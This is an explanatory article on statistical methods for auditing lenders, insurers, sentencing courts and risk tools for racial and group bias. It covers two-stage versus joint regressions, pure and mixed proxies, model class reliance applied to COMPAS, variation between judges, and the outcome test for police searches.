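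Astronomers correct the brightness of exploding stars for the shape and colour of their light, and some then related the remaining differences in brightness to the mass of the surrounding galaxy. Dixon (2021) derived the same 1 − ρ² shortfall for this method in *Biases from Non-Simultaneous Regression with Correlated Covariates*. In simulations based on five sets of real measurements, the true difference between heavy and light galaxies was about 10–30% larger than the two-stage estimate in four sets, and about twice as large in the fifth. Ecologists have used the method too. According to *On the misuse of residuals in ecology*, 8% of the papers in the *Journal of Animal Ecology* in 1999 used residuals to compare groups.

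The closest precedent comes from research on pay gaps, where economists divide the difference between two groups into a part that qualifications explain and an unexplained part that may reflect discrimination. One common technique estimates the value of qualifications from both groups together, without including group membership. Elder, Goddeeris and Haider (2010), in *Unexplained gaps and Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions*, showed that this technique systematically overstates the explained part. In the example above, it would attribute 3.6 of the 10 added points to Group B's longer records. Elder and colleagues recommend a single regression that includes group membership.

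### Putting everything in one model

For the risk assessment example, that regression is:

predicted score = a + b × (long record) + c × (Group B)

A model that includes both group and record compares the two groups among people with the same kind of record and gives the correct answer, c = 10. If rural residence is added as a second irrelevant attribute, the model gives 10 for belonging to Group B and zero for living in a rural area.

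A straight-line formula may be too simple for real decisions, so an auditor may want the flexible trees of the two-stage method. The trees could use the attribute along with everything else. Alternatively, the auditor could remove the controls' influence by using one model to predict the score from the record and another to predict group membership, then comparing the parts of the score and group membership that the models don't predict. The *Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem* chapter of an online textbook explains this approach for ordinary regression.

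In the example, 80% of people with long records are in Group B. Someone in Group B with a long record therefore has a leftover membership of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and, from the table, a leftover score of 2. For someone in Group A with a long record, the figures are −0.8 and −8. The leftover score is ten times the leftover membership in every row, so the slope is 10. Statisticians call this method double machine learning when it uses flexible models. Each prediction normally comes from a model trained on other cases, because a model can fit its own training cases too closely.

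Opposite effects in different kinds of case can still offset each other in a single coefficient, just as they can in an average gap, so the auditor should also estimate the gap separately for each kind.

Errors in the recorded controls are harder to deal with. Suppose a long record adds 30 points to a person's score, the system doesn't use group membership, and the auditor's file has the wrong record length for 10% of people. Among those whose file shows a long record, 97% of Group B really have one, but only 69% of Group A do. Group B's average score is then about 8.4 points higher at the same recorded length, and that gap appears in the joint model as an effect of group. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (2024) examines the same problem in schools, where a noisy measure of pupils' skills can make teachers seem biased by pupils' family background. Sentencing researchers usually can't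 avoid this error, but an auditor who has the exact inputs the software used can.

### A joint model of car insurance prices

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) applied joint models to quotes from 34 car insurers for an imaginary 30-year-old teacher with no accidents, in zip codes across Illinois. The models predicted the price from whether at least half of an area's residents were non-white, the area's average insurance losses, and whether it was in Chicago. With the other two factors held equal, every insurer charged $34 to $158 more a year in areas that were at least half non-white.

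The loss figures combined all insurers and dated from 2012–2014, while the quotes were from 2017. The insurance industry objected to an earlier analysis of the same data, arguing that such figures are a poor substitute for each company's own estimate of risk. If that is right, part of the gap could be the kind of error that misrecorded criminal records produce.

Huang and Hooker's warning about standard errors applies to most audits of software. An insurer's system always gives the same price for the same details, so the residuals come from the mismatch between the auditor's simple formula and the insurer's more complicated one, not from chance. Ordinary standard errors assume that the typical size of the residuals is the same everywhere, but it can be much larger for some kinds of area than for others. Huang and Hooker recommend "sandwich" standard errors, which allow that size to vary with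 the inputs. For the 34 insurers, these ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones, so an auditor can't correct the ordinary ones just by adding a safety margin.

They also replace the usual test of whether a gap differs from zero, because that test can find a gap of a few cents significant in a large log and miss a serious gap in a small one. Instead, an insurer passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within a tolerance fixed in advance. If the interval is too wide to tell, the verdict is "insufficient information" rather than a pass. They used two tolerances, one of which was 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, and all 34 insurers failed.

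### Estimating with the attribute, then averaging over it

An auditor may need a baseline for each case as well as a single estimate of the gap, for instance to flag individual decisions. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a method that can supply those baselines. The method is for models that set prices or decide eligibility when the law forbids the use of race but permitted inputs, such as zip codes, are correlated with it. Leaving race out from the start gives those inputs extra weight because they partly stand in for race, while removing the inputs makes the model less accurate.

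Their solution is to include race when estimating the model, so that the other inputs don't get extra weight as proxies for race. The designer then gives everyone the average value for race when making predictions. They tested the method on data from a US programme that selects unemployed people for help with finding work, and it preserved more accuracy than removing the contentious inputs did.

In the joint model for the risk assessment example, belonging to Group B adds 10 points. Half the people are in Group B, so averaging over the two groups adds 5 points to everyone's baseline, whatever their record. On average, Group B then scores 5 points above the baseline and Group A scores 5 below, so the full 10-point gap remains. With the same random variation as before, a rule meant to flag the top 10% flags 17.5% of Group B and 2.7% of Group A, whether their records are long or short.

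The auditor could also use Group A's treatment as the baseline for everyone. The gap would still be 10 points, but many more people in Group B would be flagged. The right baseline depends on whether the 10 points are an unlawful penalty on Group B, an unlawful discount for Group A, or some of each.

Comparing the regressions with and without the attribute shows how much of its effect ended up in the baseline. In the example, leaving out group membership makes a long record seem to add 6 points more than it does. Following Pope and Sydnor, Huang and Hooker use the change in a pricing factor's coefficient to test whether the factor partly stands in for race. When they added the racial make-up of each area to the model, the coefficient for insurance losses changed by more than 10% for 16 of the 34 insurers, and by 22% for one.

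The usual formula for the margin of error treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. None of the 34 changes was statistically significant under that formula, but all of them were under Huang and Hooker's correction. Their printed correction uses the full price where their formula for a single coefficient uses the residual, so it needs checking before anyone copies it. It may be safer to draw many random samples from the log, with replacement, run both regressions on each, and see how much the change varies.

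### What flags add to the problem

A flag depends on how widely outcomes vary as well as on their average. Suppose a system treats Groups A and B equally on average, but its scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of 10 for Group A and 15 for Group B. This could happen if developers trained it on few Group B cases, which led to larger errors in both directions for that group. If the groups are the same size and the baseline and spread ignore group membership, a rule meant to flag the top 10% flags about 14% of Group B and 5% of Group A. These rates are almost the same as when the system added 10 points to everyone in Group B.

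Better data might fix the first problem but not the second. An auditor can distinguish them by also flagging unusually lenient outcomes. If the system adds points to Group B, that group gets fewer lenient flags than Group A. If Group B's scores merely vary more, it gets more lenient flags as well. *On the Use of Absolute Residuals as Dependent Variables in Accounting Research* (Chen, Hribar and Melessa, 2023) shows a related problem: when researchers study only the size of a residual and ignore its direction, the resulting coefficients can be too large or too small.

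The choice of cut-off also changes how large a disadvantage appears. In the worked example, the system adds the same 10 points in every case, but Group B's overall flag rate is 2.2 times Group A's if the rule is meant to flag the top 25%, 3.1 times for the top 10%, and about six times for the top 1%. A ratio of flag rates is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the system does. The auditor should set the cut-off beforehand, like the other definitions, and report the gap in points or months next to the flag rates.

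### Testing many attributes

Testing many attributes carries the same risk of false alarms as trying many definitions of a similar case, and LASSO does not eliminate that risk. If an auditor tests 50 attributes at a 5% false-alarm rate and none of them matters, on average two or three will look significant.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which makes it 0.1% for each of the 50 attributes. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%, but the auditor needs slightly more than twice as many cases to have the same chance of finding an effect of a given size. An auditor who only needs a list of attributes to investigate further can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms on that list.

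Which tests to correct for together depends on the conclusion. Huang and Hooker correct for several suspect factors within one insurer but not for the number of insurers, because each verdict concerns only one insurer. A regulator who audited 34 insurers and publicised only the worst result would need to correct for all 34. In most audits, the best protection is to name one or two attributes in advance as the main test and describe everything else as exploratory.

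### When two stages are still useful

The two-stage form works well for choosing which cases a person should review. A public defender with 500 old sentences and time to read 50 can rank them by how far each exceeds its baseline. A poor choice wastes only the time it takes to read a file. Even for this use, the baseline should come from a joint model with averaging if the data allow it. In the worked example, the ordinary baseline flags 28% of Group B people with short records and only 12% of those with long ones, although the system added 10 points to all of them. A reviewer using those flags would miss more of the people with long records.

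Two stages also save computing time when screening a very large number of attributes that have little correlation with the controls, as in genetics. The auditor can check that correlation by predicting each attribute from the controls. If the controls account for only 1% of an attribute's variation, the shortfall in the second-stage coefficient is 1%, and the joint model is hardly worth the extra effort for screening.

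Sometimes the only evidence is someone else's published two-stage result. For a single attribute and an outcome measured in months or points, a reader who knows the share of the attribute's variation that the controls predict can recover the full gap by dividing the published gap by one minus that share. In the worked example the share is 0.36, so the full gap is 6.4 ÷ 0.64 = 10 points. This does not work for flags, or for one attribute picked from a second-stage model with many. Without that share, a large gap is still good evidence that the groups' outcomes differ among people with the same recorded factors, if the records are accurate and the baseline fits all kinds of case. A gap near zero is much weaker evidence of equal treatment, because the first stage may already have removed most of the difference.

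## Reliance through proxies, and a system compared with itself

A single regression removes the shortfall in the two-stage estimate, but it can't detect reliance on an attribute through one of its control variables. If a lender's software never receives race but charges more in certain postcodes, a model that controls for postcode will show no racial gap, regardless of how the lender chose those postcodes.

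### Pure and mixed proxies

A system can use race directly if it receives race as an input, and it can still rely on race through a proxy if it doesn't. How objectionable reliance through a proxy is depends partly on whether the proxy has any value apart from its correlation with race.

A pure proxy predicts repayment, or something else the lender legitimately wants to know, only because it predicts group membership. A mixed proxy predicts group membership but also predicts repayment among people of the same group. The invented default rates below show the difference. The lender has equal numbers of applicants from Groups A and B, and 80% of Group B and 20% of Group A live in postcodes it classes as high-risk.

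| Default rate | Postcode is a pure proxy | Postcode is a mixed proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, low-risk postcode | 10% | 12% |
| Group A, high-risk postcode | 10% | 18% |
| Group B, low-risk postcode | 20% | 12% |
| Group B, high-risk postcode | 20% | 18% |
| Everyone, low-risk postcode | 12% | 12% |
| Everyone, high-risk postcode | 18% | 18% |

In the first column, moving house makes no difference to anyone's risk, and the postcode works only as a substitute for race. In the second, the postcode matters and race adds nothing. But a model trained without race can learn only from the last two rows, which are the same in both columns. It would give high-risk postcodes the same extra points in either case, so reading its code wouldn't reveal which kind of proxy it was using. Telling the two apart requires records of both group membership and repayment.

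Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, explains that the US Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy describes the pure kind. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, objects that this definition makes an input's status depend on the prediction task. The same postcode could be a pure proxy in a model of loan repayment and a mixed one in a model of flood damage. That dependence seems right for an audit of reliance, though it is awkward for a company that wants one list of forbidden inputs.

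Many useful inputs probably also carry information about a legally irrelevant attribute. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who call this problem "redundant encodings" because other data still contain the information after race is deleted. That information can also be spread across several inputs. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a browsing history, which can reveal a person's gender.

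A company may deliberately choose a proxy to hide discrimination, a practice known as masking. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes accidental proxy discrimination as more common. Intent affects which legal claim is available, but a log of scores does not show whether the proxy was chosen deliberately.

### A fixed rule never departs from itself

Suppose the lender's risk score is 50, plus 20 for anyone in a high-risk postcode. If 80% of Group B and 20% of Group A live in high-risk postcodes, the average score is 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 66 in Group B and 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 54 in Group A, a gap of 12 points.

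An auditor who treats postcode as legally relevant puts it in the first-stage model. That model predicts 50 for one type of postcode and 70 for the other, which is what everybody gets. Every residual is zero, so there is nothing to flag or for the second stage to explain. A single regression with both postcode and group likewise gives coefficients of 20 for postcode and zero for group.

If the auditor leaves out postcode as irrelevant, the model predicts 60 for everyone and the full 12-point gap appears in the residuals. Even then, the flag rule from the sentencing study would not detect it. The scores have a standard deviation of 10, so a cut-off meant to flag the top 10% falls at about 73, which is above the highest possible score, and the rule flags no one. A cut-off meant to flag the top 25% falls at about 67 and flags 80% of Group B and 20% of Group A.

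The verdict therefore depends on how the auditor classified postcode, which is a legal judgement made before any statistical analysis. Sentencing research has this difficulty too, as the argument over the presumptive sentence showed, but its residuals still contain some variation because judges given the same file can impose different sentences. A fixed rule always gives the same score for the same inputs, so if the auditor's first-stage model includes all of those inputs and fits perfectly, every residual is zero.

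The first-stage model will not fit perfectly, and flags will appear where it fits badly. Suppose the lender adds 20 points once an applicant's debts pass 40% of income, but the model smooths this jump into a slope between 35% and 45%. An applicant at 41% then gets 20 points when the model predicts 12. If many Group B applicants have debts just above 40% of income, the group will get extra flags even though the lender's rule treats everyone with the same ratio of debt to income alike.

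Residuals will still differ by race if the system uses race directly and the first-stage model leaves it out, or if the system uses a correlated input that is missing from the log. Human overrides and systems that answer the same case differently from one run to the next also leave variation to study. More sophisticated statistics don't remove the limit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) includes a method for opaque rankings that uses a flexible model instead of a straight line to test whether rank still depends on group after accounting for the recorded inputs. This method would also find nothing if it were applied to the postcode rule with postcode among those inputs.

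### What many judges provide

Suppose ten judges have equal caseloads, and one of them adds 20 months for defendants from one postcode while the others add nothing. The pooled baseline for that postcode rises by two months, and the tenth judge's sentences there are 18 months above it. The comparison detects this judge even though the baseline includes postcode. If all ten judges added 20 months, it would detect none of them, because the baseline would rise by the same amount.

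Comparing judges also helps when facts missing from the files might explain an average racial gap in sentences. Rhodes and colleagues found that the gap varied among federal judges and argue that general differences between Black and White defendants cannot explain this variation. They also found that many judges were harsh or lenient to everyone, a disparity that is not necessarily racial.

Their argument holds only if unrecorded differences are about the same in every judge's caseload. When Rhodes and colleagues compared judges within districts instead of within the larger judicial circuits, the estimated spread between judges fell by about a third for White defendants and a quarter for Black defendants, so some of the spread came from differences between places rather than between judges. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compares only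 judges in the same courthouse, where cases are generally assigned at random. Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, relied on random assignment in Cook County, Illinois. They simulated how much the racial gap would vary between judges if race played no part in sentencing, then compared the actual variation with the simulated variation.

Racial disparity in sentencing can vary widely between judges. In *Racial Disparities in Criminal Sentencing Vary Considerably across Federal Judges*, Goldrosen, Smith and colleagues (2023) analysed 380,000 federal sentences from 2006–2019. With case characteristics and district held equal, Black defendants' sentences were 13% longer than White defendants' on average, but 39% longer under a judge whose gap was one standard deviation above average. By the same arithmetic, they would be about 8% shorter under a judge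 whose gap was one standard deviation below average.

Estimates for a single judge are much less reliable. Bastian's *Racially Disparate Sentencing Patterns Prevalent Amongst Federal Judges* reports that the median judge in the study had sentenced only 69 Black defendants. If a judge has sentenced 69 Black and 150 White defendants, and predicted sentences are typically off by 20 months, the margin of error for the racial gap is about six months either way. Six of the seven researchers had earlier published estimates for named judges but withdrew them because they no longer had enough confidence in the results, according to *“The most discriminatory federal judges” update* (2021). A software auditor, by contrast, has perhaps 100,000 decisions from one decision-maker but no other decision-makers to compare it with.

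Individual judges can behave much like fixed rules. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, the researchers searched for every small decision tree that predicted the rulings about as well as the best one. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of rulings contradicted all of these trees. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of those rulings and traced every one to a form or data-entry error, charges outside the county, or some detail of the case missing from the data. These departures from a magistrate's own pattern most plausibly show gaps in the data, much as flags from comparing a system with itself would.

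The revealing differences were between magistrates. Similar cases got the same ruling 76% of the time when one magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or under. The 55% figure may understate agreement in ordinary cases, because the matching procedure probably selected cases in which disagreement was more likely. Magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases studied, so two randomly chosen rulings would match about 71% of the time even if magistrates ignored the facts.

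Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, found a similar pattern in French child custody rulings. Models trained on one judge's rulings predicted that judge's decisions better than a general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings, but they did not transfer to other judges.

### Other baselines for an automated system

An auditor could compare the lender's software with somebody or something else. In the postcode example, suppose the comparison adds b points for a high-risk postcode where the software adds 20. The gap that remains between the groups is:

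(0.8 − 0.2) × (20 − b) = 0.6 × (20 − b)

The values of b below are invented.

| Baseline | Points for the postcode (b) | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own past scores | 20 | 0 |
| The previous version | 20 | 0 |
| Human loan officers | 15 | 3 |
| A rival lender | 30 | −6 |
| A written policy that ignores postcode | 0 | 12 |

The software is the same in every row, but the results range from no disparity to a serious one, and in one row it appears to favor Group B. The auditor measures the difference between two rules.

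Human decisions on the same cases are the nearest equivalent to a panel of judges. They need to be independent of the software, because a loan officer who has seen its score may follow it. If the software was trained on human decisions, it could also have copied their treatment of postcodes. People are not necessarily the better standard, either. Manchanda and colleagues cite earlier research on bail in New York City, in which simple models predicted missed court dates better than judges did and could have reduced both jailing and racial disparities. Software could make similar improvements on human decisions and still rely on race.

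Comparing refusal rates is also not enough, because two decision-makers who each approve half of their cases might agree on every case or on none (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026, *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*). The auditor should check whether the software and the officers refuse the same people, and the race of those on whom they disagree.

Comparing the software with an earlier version is useful when someone knows what changed. If the lender removes postcode as an input and the gap on the same applications falls from 12 points to zero, the old version's gap depended on its use of postcode. Comparing two versions that both use postcode can't show whether postcode contributes to the gap. The auditor should run both versions on the same set of applications, since the mix of applicants may have changed between releases.

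Rival systems often share data and methods, so they may also share a disparity, which comparing them would not reveal. Rivals also serve different customers, which may explain differences in their decisions. Auerbach and Sobel compare each asylum judge only with colleagues who could have received the same cases, and find much less disparity than earlier studies that compared raw approval rates. A lender's auditor could similarly send the same applications to several lenders, but comparing two lenders' own logs would not be enough.

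Comparing decisions with a written rule avoids the problem of shared habits. Auerbach and Sobel call this a gold standard and contrast it with the community standard set by colleagues, which cannot reveal discrimination that everyone practises. Bushway and Piehl used Maryland's sentencing guidelines similarly. For a public benefit, the legislation may be precise enough to use as the rule. A lender's credit policy usually isn't, and if it was written to describe the software, it will contain the same 20 points.

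For most private systems, the human and written baselines are the most useful, because they can differ from the software for reasons other than a rival's business or a change of version. Agreement with either baseline doesn't show that the software is right.

### Model class reliance and COMPAS

The alternative is to measure how much a system depends on each input, without any baseline. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on an input as:

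reliance = prediction error with the input scrambled ÷ ordinary prediction error

Scrambling an input gives each person the value of another person chosen at random. A reliance of 1 means the input makes no difference to accuracy, and 2 means scrambling it doubles the error.

Suppose the lender's score also depends on things missing from the log, and the auditor's best model, which uses postcode, has an average squared error of 50. After the postcodes are scrambled, half of the applicants have the wrong type of postcode and their predictions move by 20 points, which adds 0.5 × 20² = 200 to the error. The model's reliance on postcode is 250 ÷ 50 = 5. Its reliance on race is 1 because it doesn't use race.

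Now suppose segregation is much stronger, with 99% of Group B and 1% of Group A in high-risk postcodes. A second model that uses race instead of postcode would have an error of about 54, almost as low as the first model's, but its reliance on race would be about 4.6. The log provides little evidence of which model better describes the lender's real rule. Fisher and colleagues therefore report the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a chosen type that predict nearly as well as a reference model, a range they call model class reliance.

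Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool from Northpointe (now Equivant) that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. COMPAS does not take race as an input, but its formula is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it uses inputs that predict race. Most of the public argument about COMPAS concerns error rates, whereas Fisher and colleagues wanted to know what information the scores depend on.

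Their data covered 3,373 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida. They classed age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony as "admissible", and race and sex as "inadmissible". They fitted a flexible family of models to the violent-reoffending score, using 500 defendants to set up the models and the rest to measure reliance. They counted a model as good if its error was at most about 10% above the reference model's.

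| | Reference model | Range among good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00–1.56 | 1.00–1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77–3.61 | 1.62–3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex could raise a good model's error by at most 56%, while scrambling the admissible inputs raised it by at least 77%. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race, sex and their unmeasured proxies play at most a modest part in the COMPAS score. This assumes that at least one good model in the family they tested relies on these attributes as much as COMPAS does, which nobody can check without the COMPAS formula.

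Like the postcode result, this result depends on which attributes are classified as admissible. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that prior convictions may stand in for race where police arrest people unequally. Because they are on the admissible list, any reliance on race through them raises the second row of the table, not the first.

The ratio can also be low because the prediction is poor. If the auditor's model of the lender's score had a squared error of 500 instead of 50, the same 20 points for postcode would give a reliance of only 700 ÷ 500 = 1.4. COMPAS presumably uses much more than the five facts in this data set, so the error may be large. An upper limit of 1.56 therefore doesn't show that race or its proxies move the score by only a few points.

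The same paper describes a version that scrambles an input only among people who match on the other inputs. In the original postcode example, scrambling postcodes within each group gives a reliance of about 3.6 instead of 5, so much of the postcode's contribution to accuracy does not come from predicting group membership. This version also avoids testing a model on combinations of inputs that never occur, but it needs enough people who match, or further assumptions where there are too few.

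### Predicting the attribute from the inputs

A simpler check is to train a model to predict race from the system's inputs. If the model succeeds, the inputs could stand in for race. Lenders do something like this one input at a time. Sharma cites research in which lenders described keeping green, yellow and red lists of variables without clear guidance from regulators on how to classify them.

Sharma's own test looks for the range of values in which a group is most concentrated. Average measures such as correlation can miss a value that only a few members of a group have and nobody outside it has, but a complicated model could use that value to single those people out. The test measures the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more common the value is inside the group than outside it.

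For the high-risk postcodes, the Bayes factor is 80% ÷ 20% = 4. If Group B makes up half of all applicants, 80% of the people in those postcodes belong to it. If Group B makes up 3% of applicants, that share falls to 11%, although the postcode is equally informative in both cases. If a rule called an input a proxy when 95% of people with some value belong to the group, it would require a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half of applicants and 614 for one that makes up 3%. Sharma recommends fixing the Bayes factor instead, so that small groups get the same protection.

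Lenders could set this threshold by reference to inputs they already accept. Credit scores, for instance, differ between racial groups, but the industry does not treat them as proxies. This approach is practical, but it builds existing conventions into the test, including any that are wrong.

Inputs can predict race without the system using that information. A lender might record postcodes only to send letters. Ferrara's thesis also contains the Equal Treatment Inspector, a test that comes closer to detecting use. It splits each decision into the contributions of its inputs and tries to predict group membership from those contributions. An input that the system ignores contributes nothing, so it cannot improve the prediction.

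This can reveal reliance that doesn't show up in outcomes. Suppose the lender also subtracts 20 points for membership of a credit union that 80% of Group B and 20% of Group A have joined. The average gap falls to zero, but Group B members in high-risk postcodes who haven't joined the credit union are still penalised for their address. The contributions of the two inputs would still differ between the groups. But the contributions of a lawful input such as income would also differ, so a successful prediction is a reason to examine the inputs, not proof of discrimination.

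### Looking inside the program

An auditor who has the program can check prediction and use together. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, say that a program uses a proxy if some step in its calculation is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also affects the output. They illustrate this with a bank that uses zip codes:

- The bank offers loans only in mostly White zip codes. This is proxy use.
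- It uses a mixture of zip codes that, taken together, are unrelated to race. This is not proxy use, although the full zip code would predict race.
- It separates applicants by mostly White and mostly Black zip codes, then hides this by also making offers to people who have little interest in a loan. Offers are no longer correlated with race, but a step in the calculation still is, so this counts as proxy use.

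Their measure of association, for a step X and an attribute Z, is:

association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] ÷ H(X,Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about the step once the attribute is known, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The association is 0 if the step and the attribute are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For the lender's postcode step, both conditional entropies are 0.72 and the joint entropy is 1.72, so the association is 0.16. That looks small for an input that predicts the group correctly eight times in ten, so thresholds on this scale need to be set carefully.

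The influence of a step is the chance that replacing its value with another person's changes the decision. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 60, the influence of the postcode step is 0.5. An auditor sets a threshold for each measure and examines the steps that exceed both.

As a test, Datta and colleagues removed gender from a standard data set of about 48,000 people and trained a decision tree to predict high income, which they treated as approval for a loan. Using their program, they found that the first split in the tree depended on relationship status, whose possible values include "husband" and "wife". A person still has to decide whether such a use is acceptable. In another data set, the step most associated with gender checked for joblessness, which a lender could probably justify.

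The method can miss a large number of weak proxies scattered through the program, and it does not handle code deliberately written to evade it. Datta and colleagues left deep learning, the basis of today's language models, for later work.

It also needs the code because, as Datta and colleagues proved, no definition based only on how inputs relate to outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once. These include ignoring inputs that the system never uses and treating a perfect substitute for race like race itself. Under a definition based on code, however, two programs that always give the same answers can get different verdicts. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) reaches a similar result for explanations of single decisions. People refused by either of two programs that give the same answers have the same complaint, so code is better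 evidence of where a proxy operates than of whether anyone was treated worse. An auditor who can submit new cases can also alter the postcode and run the system again.

### When every input predicts race a little

Almost any fact about a person is slightly more common in one racial group than another. If a million applicants are split equally between two groups, and 50.5% of one group and 50% of the other have some attribute, the usual statistical tests will clearly show that the attribute is associated with group membership. Banning every input with such an association would leave a lender with almost no inputs to use. Barocas and Selbst make the related point that removing inputs which encode group membership often removes information the decision legitimately needs.

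Thresholds deal with the trivial cases. Datta and colleagues also require that an input and race predict each other before the input counts as a proxy. Otherwise the full set of inputs to almost any machine-learning model would count as one.

But clearing inputs one at a time is risky. Suppose a system has 100 inputs, each a trait found in 55% of Group B and 45% of Group A, and the traits are otherwise unrelated. Someone using a single input could guess a person's group correctly only 55% of the time, but using all 100 they could do so about 84% of the time, which is more accurate than guessing from the postcode.

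Measuring how much each input contributes to the gap is more useful. In a score that adds up points, an input's contribution is its points multiplied by the difference in how common it is between the groups, so the postcode contributes 20 × 0.6 = 12 points. If each of the 100 weak inputs adds two points, each contributes 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and an auditor might reasonably ignore any one of them, but together they contribute 20. The auditor should therefore add up the contributions before dismissing any input as too weak to matter, and ask the lender to justify the large ones individually and the small ones as a set.

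## Auditing when the correct decision is unknown

An auditor who adds up the contribution of each input can see how a system produces a gap between groups, but not whether its decisions are right. For example, a lender's log of scores doesn't show whether its postcode rule predicts default well. The auditor needs ground truth for that, and people use the term to mean several different things.

### Later events, rulings and standards

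People often judge whether a decision was correct by a later event, such as a rearrest, a loan default or a confirmed fraud. They may also compare it with the decision of an expert or a court, such as a tribunal's ruling that somebody was entitled to a benefit. Researchers who compare a language model's sentencing decisions with those of human judges use the judges' decisions as the benchmark. Other people use a legal or moral standard, such as the rule that a sentence should be no longer than necessary.

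These can point in different directions. A borrower may default after an illness that no lender could have foreseen, so the default doesn't make the loan a mistake. An expert may share the very prejudice that the auditor is looking for. What is available also varies a lot between decisions:

| Decision | Later event | Expert or court decision | Legal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a prison sentence | None that shows the right length | Appeal rulings, in a few cases | Exists, but gives no number of months |
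| Bail | Rearrest or missed court date, if released | A second judge's review | Detention only for danger or flight |
| Loan | Default, if approved | An underwriter's review | Mostly a list of forbidden reasons |
| Benefit claim | Little needed, since the facts already exist | Tribunal rulings, if the claimant appeals | Usually precise |
| Choice of whom to audit for tax | Errors found, if audited | Court rulings, if the taxpayer objects | Precise about tax owed, vague about whom to audit |

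Sentencing is the hardest case. Rearrest after release is some evidence of whether a sentence protected the public, but a sentence also punishes past harm, and no later event can show how many months in prison that harm deserved.

Even a recorded event may be a poor measure of what is legally relevant. Meyer and colleagues point out that bail tools usually predict any rearrest or missed court date, although most rearrests are not for violence and people miss court for many reasons besides flight. They cite a review of a Colorado tool that placed anyone who had missed a court date in the past year in a high-risk category. By the court's standards, 28% of the missed dates had little or no consequence.

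### What flags can show without any of these

A model of flags can show that some decisions depart from usual practice and that these departures are more common for some people than for others. But whether a decision follows usual practice does not determine whether it is correct.

Suppose a benefits system misreads weekly wages and overstates the income of everyone paid weekly. It refuses 990 of 1,000 such claimants, all of whom qualify, and 800 of the 1,000 belong to Group B. Pay frequency is a legitimate input because the agency needs it to calculate income, so an auditor would put it in the baseline. The first-stage model would predict refusal for weekly-paid claimants, so the audit would flag none of the 990 refusals. The ten approvals, made by caseworkers who noticed the mistake, would look unusually lenient.

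The method also cannot detect harshness that judges share, because it uses their usual practice as the baseline. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes current practice is "more or less reasonable" except at the extremes, and that others could reasonably prefer a baseline drawn from other countries or from a view about what long sentences achieve. They also expect the opposite complaint, that the method is too hard on judges, who may know things about a defendant that the data leave out. They cannot check the model's predictions and spreads against the true values, because nobody knows them.

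### The outcome test

Where a later event exists, an auditor can look at how often decisions turn out well. The economist Gary Becker reasoned that a lender prejudiced against a group would demand more of its members, so those who did get loans should default less often than other borrowers. For police searches, the prediction is that officers who search a group on weaker suspicion will find contraband less often. The reasoning goes like this:

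1. An officer judges how likely each driver is to be carrying contraband, and searches those above some threshold.
2. An unprejudiced officer uses the same threshold for everyone, say 20%.
3. The least suspicious driver whom that officer searches then has a 20% chance of carrying contraband, whichever group the driver belongs to.
4. If a prejudiced officer lowers the threshold to 10% for Group B, the least suspicious Group B driver searched has only a 10% chance.

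The test should therefore compare drivers at the threshold. Police records usually show only the success rate of all searches, which also depends on how many drivers were far above the threshold. The invented figures below give the number of drivers searched at each level of suspicion.

| Chance of contraband | Group A, threshold 20% | Group B, threshold 20% | Group B, threshold 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
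| 10% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 25% | 50 | 90 | 24 |
| 75% | 50 | 10 | 56 |
| Success rate of all searches | 50% | 30% | 50% |

In the second column, the officer treats both groups alike, but searches of Group B succeed much less often because few of its drivers are highly suspicious. In the third, the officer searches Group B on weaker evidence, yet searches of both groups succeed equally often. An auditor who only compared success rates would wrongly find bias in the second column and miss it in the third. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

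In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (2001), Knowles, Persico and Todd argued that average search success rates are enough to test for prejudice if drivers respond to the police. In their model, officers search the most suspicious types of driver more often, which discourages those drivers from carrying drugs until searches of them find drugs no more often than searches of anyone else. Unprejudiced officers would then have the same success rate with every group. On a Maryland highway, Black people made up 18% of drivers but 63% of those searched. The police found drugs in about a third of searches of both Black and White drivers, which under the model indicates no prejudice against Black drivers. The success rate for Hispanic drivers was only 11%, which suggests prejudice against them.

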